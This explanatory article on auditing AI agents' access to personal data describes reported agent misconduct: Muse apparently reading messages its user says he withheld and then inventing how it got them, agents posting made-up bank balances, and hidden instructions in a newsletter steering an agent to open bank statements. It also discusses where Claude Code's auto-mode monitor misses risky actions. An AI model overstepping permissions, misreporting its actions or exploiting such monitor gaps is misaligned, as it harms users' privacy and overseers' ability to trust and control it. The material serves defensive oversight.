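
Users' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes its basic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed these mistakes in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they didn't fix them, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

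Seeing a visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the gap remained after adjusting for that. A user who has just caught her agent reading something private may therefore check the next few entries carefully and then relax.

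Professionals take shortcuts too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that some software developers treat passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports that 17 developers interviewed relied more on spot checks and rules of thumb than on full review. A household user takes a similar shortcut by assuming that an agent behaved well because the plumber was paid.

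### What a second model gains and misses

A second AI model can read every entry without getting tired. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to judge certain actions before they run. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. It also doesn't receive the tools' results, because these could contain hidden instructions. A separate check scans the results for them.

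The results depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which auto mode did far worse than in Anthropic's own tests. The stress test used 128 deliberately varied requests, such as cleaning up code branches or cancelling jobs.

| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions it missed | Harmless actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions at Anthropic | – | 0.4% |
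| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 17% | – |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| The dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| 253 actions in the stress test | 81% | 19.8% |

Part of the difference is because 93 of the 253 actions in the stress test never reached the second model, which is meant to check only some actions. Among the 160 that did, it still missed 70.3% of the risky ones. Another Claude model labelled which actions were risky, with some human checking, so the labels may contain errors. Vague requests also make it hard to tell what the user had authorised.

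Anthropic found the same difficulty in the 52 real cases. In most of the misses it examined, the second model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the second model took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An audit of personal data would raise similar questions, such as whether "sort out my travel" covers opening a passport scan.

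These tests show little about reading, because auto mode allows file reads without a check by the second model. That makes sense for preventing damage, since reading a file doesn't change it, but reading alone may be enough to violate the user's privacy. An audit model would have to judge reads too, and its error rate on them could be quite different from the rates in these tests.

Leaving out the tools' results also limits what the second model can check. Anthropic notes that it can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a search result or made it up. A model auditing the train booking would have the same problem. It would need to read the newsletter to explain why the agent opened the bank statements, but that would expose it to the same hidden instruction. One answer is to run two checks, one that compares requests with actions and another that only looks for instructions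 in the material the agent read, and show the user both results.

Summaries can also make people overconfident, so a neat summary of an unreliable record may be worse than a messy one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, marking each requirement the agent had met. The researchers wrote the content by hand but copied any false claims in the agent's record. Twelve participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with this display and 73% with the ordinary list of steps, which isn't a meaningful difference in such a small study. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the list of steps.

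### A view that takes a few minutes to read

Grouping entries by task should help users judge them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Some of those rejections are probably about preferences and not safety, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and some used them to find errors.

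The layout below applies these findings to the day of the plumber's invoice. Nobody has tested this exact version. It has no green ticks, and every line should link to the original log entry.

| Part of the view | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Each request in the user's words, with the number of accesses | "Find the plumber's unpaid invoice": one search, six messages opened |
| Sent out | Personal data that went to someone else, and who received it | Her name and £180 to the payment service |
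| Saved | New notes in the agent's memory | "Patient at the clinic" |
| Unexpected | Up to five accesses the task didn't seem to need, each with the step before it | Opened the clinic's bill after searching for "invoice" |
| Assumptions | Choices the agent made without asking | Any message containing "invoice" might be the right one |
| Not covered | Routes for which no record exists | Pages opened in the cloud browser |
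| Random check | Three entries that the software considered routine | Read the calendar at 09:10 for a dentist's appointment |

The random check tests the software that sorts the entries. With 300 entries a day, three random ones have only a 1% chance of including a particular bad access. But if 5% of the entries the software marks as routine are wrongly marked, a user who checks three of them a day should find four or five mistakes in a month.

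## Deciding whether an alarm is false or real

An alarm can be an indicator dot that lights up for no obvious reason, an unfamiliar entry in an access history, a warning from an audit program, or a remark by the agent about something the user never told it. To interpret an alarm, the user has to work out whether any access happened and, if so, whether she had allowed it and could have expected it.

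### Four possible verdicts

The examples in the table continue the case of the woman whose agent looked for a plumber's invoice.

| Verdict | Example | Evidence that would establish it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing was accessed and the agent made it up | It mentions a text message from her bank that she never received | The content matches nothing real, and records covering every route show no access | Correct the agent's memory and trust its other reports less |
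| Permitted and expected | It opened the plumber's invoice | An access that her request plainly called for | None |
| Permitted but not foreseen | It opened the clinic's bill, because she had let it read the whole mailbox | An access within the permissions in force at the time | Narrow the permission, delete what the agent saved, and complain if the setup screens were misleading |
| Beyond the permissions | It opened her Documents folder after she had limited it to Downloads | A dated access, and a dated list of permissions that doesn't cover it | Save the evidence, cut off the access and report it |

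Permissions here include the user's choices in both the agent's own settings and the operating system. Suppose a user gives an agent Full Disk Access on her Mac but declines its connector for Messages. If the agent reads her messages anyway, macOS has worked correctly, but the agent has gone beyond what she allowed.

The third verdict causes many arguments between companies and users, because the user did consent but had no idea what she was allowing. Macs are especially prone to this. Gruber (2026) points out in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* that iPhone users can agree to everything an app asks for without letting it read their email or encrypted messages. Many people assume that a Mac protects them in the same way, so they click OK on every request and give the app access to almost everything on the disk.

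One alarm may also require separate judgments about whether the agent had permission and whether it told the truth. For example, an agent can read a real message and then make up how it got the message. The false story is a reason to distrust the agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent had permission to read the message.

### Jason Aten's dispute with Meta

In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., wrote that Muse had read his private messages. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes his account. He was discussing the new iPhones with Stephen Robles, his podcast co-host. Moments later, Muse sent him a notification that suggested turning the conversation into a column and offered to do the research. It also mentioned a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten said that he had never given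 Muse permission to read his messages and that he remembered choosing not to.

Muse first said it had read Reece's notifications, an explanation he calls a clear hallucination. Reading them would have been difficult, because iPhone apps can't read other apps' notifications and macOS has protected its stored notifications since 2024. However, an app that records the screen might capture a notification as it appears.

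Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, disputed the story. TechCrunch, quoted by Reece, reported on 30 September that Meta did not believe Muse had read the messages without Aten's consent. Stone said Muse needs both Full Disk Access and its Messages connector to read them (Heer, 2026, *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*). David Singleton of the Muse team made a similar argument in the Marketplace dispute.

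Aten replied in a second column that he had explicitly declined to connect Messages, but found it enabled when he checked Muse's settings afterwards. He also seemed to suggest that Muse could still read his messages after he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off. Heer stresses that Aten doesn't say this outright and that the order of events is confusing.

#### What two developers tested

Reece makes the Mac app Micro.blog. Like Muse, it runs outside the sandbox, a set of restrictions that macOS places on many apps. He added code that tried to open the Messages database on his own Mac. macOS blocks this unless the app has Full Disk Access.

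He then tried using his app to control another app that might already have Full Disk Access, such as Terminal. macOS displayed a separate request for permission to control Terminal, and Reece thinks Aten would have noticed it. He is "pretty confident" that Muse doesn't read the database without permission.

Jeff Johnson, another Mac developer, recorded Muse's first run on a virtual Mac. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, quotes Johnson's explanation that an app can only open the right page of System Settings, where the user has to grant Full Disk Access by hand. Johnson concluded that if Muse uploaded the database, Aten must have granted this access at some point. Tsai thinks that Muse probably asked for it and that Aten either forgot granting it or didn't understand what he was doing.

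These tests are good evidence of how macOS normally protects the database, but Muse may not have used the database. When Reuters later tested Muse with Signal on a Mac, Muse took the text from the screen, which should need neither of the permissions Stone named. The earlier tests also can't rule out an unknown flaw in macOS. Tsai's *Posts Tagged “Transparency Consent and Control (TCC)”*, an index of his posts on the Mac's permission system, lists several past problems. One is Sploitlight, a flaw Microsoft reported in 2025 that let an app get protected data through the Mac's search function.

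#### Rival explanations and the records that would separate them

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Aten granted both permissions, then forgot or hadn't understood | He changed both settings before the notification arrived | The Mac's record of permission changes and Meta's record of connector changes |
| He granted Full Disk Access but declined the connector, and Muse enabled it anyway | The connector went on without any action by him | Meta's record, if it shows what caused the change |
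| He switched Full Disk Access on and then off, but Muse kept its access | Muse could read new messages until it restarted | Times of the permission changes and of Muse's restarts |
| He switched it on and then off, but Muse had kept a copy | Muse knew only messages from before he switched it off | The date of the newest message Muse knew about |
| Muse read the conversation from the screen | The messages were visible, and Muse didn't open the database | A file trace and Muse's log of screenshots |
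| Muse read his notifications, as it said | Muse knew the messages he received but not his own replies | A log of the text that reached the model |
| Muse used another app that had Full Disk Access | That app opened the database, and Muse had permission to control it | A file trace and the list of Automation permissions |
| A flaw in macOS let Muse in | Muse opened the database without Full Disk Access, and others may be able to repeat this | A file trace and the Mac's record of permission changes |

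Some details make the less obvious explanations possible. North Pole Security's *Protect iMessage Database from Unauthorized Access* warns that programs can read the Messages database through a terminal app that already has Full Disk Access. According to the setup guide for macos-messages, a program that reads the same database, Full Disk Access takes effect only after the user quits and reopens the app. If revoking Full Disk Access works the same way, Muse could have kept its access until it was closed.

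Malware is a less likely explanation. *Meta Muse Flaw Exposed Mac Users* (Gonzales, 2026) describes a since-patched flaw that could have let malicious software already on a Mac hijack Muse and abuse its permissions. That might explain stolen messages, but it would hardly explain an offer to research a column. The attacker would also have depended on permissions the user had already granted.

If Aten's account of the notification is accurate, Muse almost certainly had access to real data, because it is very unlikely to have guessed both the subject of his conversation and his editor's message. If it read the database, Aten had probably granted Full Disk Access at some point, since neither developer found another way to read it.

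That still doesn't decide between the third and fourth verdicts. If Aten also enabled the connector, perhaps while hurrying through a setup screen, he permitted the access without foreseeing it. If he declined and Muse enabled it, Muse went beyond what he had permitted. Johnson's recording shows the questions a new Muse user sees, but not how Aten answered them.

Meta's servers may hold the most useful record, which would show when the connector was turned on and whether Aten's click did it. Stone's statement of what Meta believes can't replace that record. On the Mac, security software has been able to get notices of permission changes since macOS 15.4, released in 2025, but only if it is running when the change happens, and few columnists would have had it running. An ordinary user also can't work out which files were accessed, because macOS offers no way to see what an app with Full Disk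 Access did, as Tsai complains.

### Bank balances that may have been invented

In Aten's case the messages were real, and the dispute is about permission. In other cases it isn't clear that the agent had any real data. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta employees, in internal posts reviewed by Reuters, described Muse posting bank balances and inventing purchases, and also reported stray chats. Meta called many of these cases hallucinations, and Reuters could not establish whether any real data had leaked.

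A user can partly test this explanation by comparing the balance with those in her real accounts. She should include balances from the days before the message, because the agent may have seen an older statement. She should also check both the current and the available balance, since pending payments make them differ.

An exact match is strong evidence that the agent didn't invent the balance. Suppose an invented balance is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $9,999.99. It then has a one in a million chance of matching a particular figure to the cent. If she compares it with 30 days of balances on three accounts, which is up to 90 figures, the chance can rise to about one in 11,000. Real models probably produce round or typical amounts more often, so a match with $2,000.00 is much weaker evidence than a match with $2,316.48.

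The next step is to look for any access that could have given the agent the figure. The bank's sign-in history and the agent's bank connector are the obvious places to check, but the figure might also have come from an emailed statement, a notification or the agent's memory.

| | A record shows a relevant access | No record shows one |
|---|---|---|
| The figure matches her account | The agent had real data, so the question is whether she had allowed it | It probably had real data from a route with no record |
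| The figure matches nothing of hers | It may have misread or mixed up real data | It probably invented the figure, unless the figure belongs to someone else |

The last possibility is the most worrying, and a user can't check it because she can't see other people's accounts. If a chat or balance includes a stranger's name or account digits, she should send it privately to the company rather than post it online.

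The company can run a better test by checking whether the figure was in the text the model received before it wrote the message. If that text is complete and doesn't contain the figure, or other figures from which the model could have calculated it, the model made it up. If the text does contain the figure, the company can trace where it came from. Meta's claim that many cases were hallucinations would be much more convincing with this evidence for each one. The claim also doesn't explain what happened in the other cases.

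### Why most alarms from a good detector can be false

Audit programs flag suspicious sessions automatically. If real violations are rare, most of these flags can be false alarms, even when the program is accurate. The figures below are illustrative because nobody has published a reliable rate of violations for agents such as Muse.

Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 contains a violation, and that a detector catches 90% of violations but also flags 2% of clean sessions. The share of its alarms that are real is

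(0.001 × 0.90) ÷ (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.02) = 4.3%

Suppose a second detector has the same rates and makes its errors independently of the first. The table shows what happens in 100,000 sessions.

| | Sessions | Flagged by one detector | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a violation | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 1,998 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that are real | – | 4% | 67% |

Requiring both detectors to agree removes nearly all the false alarms, but it raises the number of missed violations from 10 to 19. A user could therefore investigate immediately when both flag a session and check the other alarms weekly.

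The gain from adding a second detector depends heavily on how independent the two detectors' errors are. Two AI models that read the same log may both flag the same strange but harmless entry. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, both flag 999 clean sessions along with the 81 real violations, so only 7.5% of the joint alarms are real. It is better to pair detectors that use different evidence, such as a model that reads the agent's log and a program that compares the log with the mail provider's records.

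Even when the error rate for each action is low, the chance of a false alarm grows over a session. Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in Anthropic's own data. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a session of 15 harmless actions has about a 6% chance of at least one false alarm.

Under the original figures, if a user gives her agent 20 tasks a day, each in its own session, the agent will commit one violation every 50 days on average. The single detector would raise about 20 false alarms in the same period, so she may well have stopped reading the alarms by the time the real one arrives.

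This arithmetic applies to alarms from routine screening, where the user knows nothing else about the session. If an agent quotes a private message that she never showed it, she has strong evidence that the agent accessed the message, and the low rate of violations is no reason to dismiss that evidence.

### The belief that phones secretly listen

In his post on Muse, Reece says that nothing supports the common belief that Instagram listens through the microphone to choose advertisements. The belief is understandable, because someone who talks about running shoes and sees an advertisement for them an hour later connects the two, but forgets the conversations that no advertisement followed. Advertisers also have other information about people, such as their searches, purchases and location.

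In 2018, a team led by Northeastern University, including Elleen Pan and Jingjing Ren, tested part of this belief in *Panoptispy*, a study of 17,260 Android apps from Google Play and three other app stores. They checked which apps asked for the camera or microphone and whether the apps' code used either one. They then ran roughly half the apps on phones, using a program to tap the screen, and searched the network traffic for images, sound and video.

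They found no app secretly recording sound and sending it out, but they found apps sending pictures or videos of the screen to other companies without telling the user. The delivery app GoPuff, for example, recorded its screen while people used it and sent the video to the analytics company Appsee. The video could include a page where users entered their postcode. Android required no permission for this because the app was recording only its own screen.

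The study doesn't prove that phones never listen. The automatic tapping couldn't sign in to many apps, so it didn't reach everything a person would. The researchers could also have missed an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text. They tested Android apps as they were in 2018.

Anyone investigating an agent faces the same difficulty with coincidences. An agent that suggests new running shoes may have read a message about them, seen a receipt or guessed. The user can learn much more from a detail the agent couldn't have guessed and could have found in only one place.

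### Saving the evidence first

The user should save the evidence she has before testing anything, because each test changes the records. If the agent is still sending messages or spending money, though, she should stop it before saving the rest, by freezing the card or ending the session. She should photograph the relevant settings before stopping it only if that takes a few seconds.

She should save:

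- the agent's exact words, with the date and time visible
- its permissions, connectors and saved memories
- any access histories, audit trail and sign-in records
- the versions of the agent and the operating system
- a note of which apps and messages were on the screen, and what she had recently asked the agent to do

In the incident Aten describes, a dated screenshot of Muse's connectors taken before the notification would have shown whether Messages was already on.

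On a Mac, a free program called SetShot can take snapshots of System Settings and show changes over time. Its developer, Adam Engst, discussed it in podfeet (2026), *CCATP #844*. SetShot only needs to read the settings, but Apple makes it ask for Full Disk Access, so the user has to give a second program very broad access to check the first. Ordinary screenshots avoid this. They are also easier to interpret in macOS 27.3 because, according to Tsai, the Files & Folders page shows a red stop sign beside any app with Full Disk Access.

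### Planting a marker and repeating the event

A marker is a harmless detail that the user plants in one place to see whether the agent repeats it. It should be impossible to guess. Picking two words at random from a list of 7,776, a common size for password word lists, gives about 60 million possible combinations. Invented names also work if a web search finds nothing for them.

The marker also has to be something the agent is likely to mention. Muse contacted Aten about a column and a deadline, so a useful test would imitate that. A friend could text the user, "Can you finish the Tarnwick article by Thursday?" The user could put a different name in an email and a third in her calendar. If the agent offers to help with Tarnwick, it has seen the text message.

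The same message may still be available from the screen, a notification or a database. To narrow down the source, she can turn off notifications for that conversation and keep the messaging app closed. If the agent still finds the name, a database or cloud copy becomes the more likely source. She should keep her list of markers on paper, because an agent with access to her notes could read a list stored there.

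She should first wait to see whether the agent mentions the marker unprompted, as Muse did with Aten. If it doesn't, she can ask, "What do I need to finish this week?", without naming Tarnwick. An answer to a question shows only that the agent can reach the message, not that it would read it without being asked.

Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose an agent mentions only one in five of the messages it reads. It would stay silent in three separate tests about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and it would take 14 silent tests to bring that chance below 5%. Few people will run that many, so a direct question is more practical once the waiting test has failed.

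Some services make links and documents that send an alert when someone opens them. The alert can show when the agent opened one, even if the agent never mentions it. But an agent that extracts the text from a document may not trigger the alert, and a mail filter or another person might trigger it.

### Revoking one permission at a time

If the agent repeats the marker, the user can withdraw permissions one at a time to find out how the agent got it. She should first run the test with nothing changed to confirm that it works. After each change, she should quit and reopen the agent and use a new marker, because the agent may remember the old one.

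When an agent has two open routes to the same data, either one can make the other hard to detect. In this invented example, an agent on a Mac has three permissions that might let it read a text message.

| Round | Full Disk Access | Device Control and Data Access | Screen recording | Does the agent repeat the marker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On | Yes |
| 2 | Off | On | On | Yes |
| 3 | Off | Off | On | No |
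| 4 | On | Off | Off | Yes |

The fourth round shows that Full Disk Access is enough by itself, though she might have ruled it out if she had stopped after the second round. Comparing the second and third rounds suggests that the agent can also use Device Control and Data Access, alone or together with screen recording. She should repeat the third round, since one silent test might be chance.

If the agent can still find a new marker with every relevant permission off, she should check its cloud connectors and whether the message also reaches another device. If it can still find a new marker after she closes those routes too, that suggests a fault in the agent or the operating system.

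These tests show what the agent can do now, but not which settings were on during the original event. An update may also have changed the agent since then. If Aten had run them, he could have learned whether Muse still had a way to read new messages, but not who had enabled the connector.

### Reporting the result

The company behind the agent should normally get the report first, with a request for the records that would settle whether the alarm was real. For a case like Aten's, these are the history of the connector setting, the tool calls in the minutes before the notification, and the source of the text the model received.

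If the agent can read protected files with the permission off, the user should also report this privately to Apple's security team, because a public description could help attackers before Apple has fixed the flaw. Johnson says that reading the Messages database without Full Disk Access would be a zero-day vulnerability, meaning a flaw with no fix yet. If the alarm involves money, the user should also contact the bank immediately. In the EU and the UK, she can complain to the data protection authority if the company won't provide her data.

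The report should list the events in order, including what the user granted, refused and switched off, and when. It should also include both failed and successful tests. Heer and Johnson found Aten's description of events confusing, which made it harder to reproduce what he had seen.
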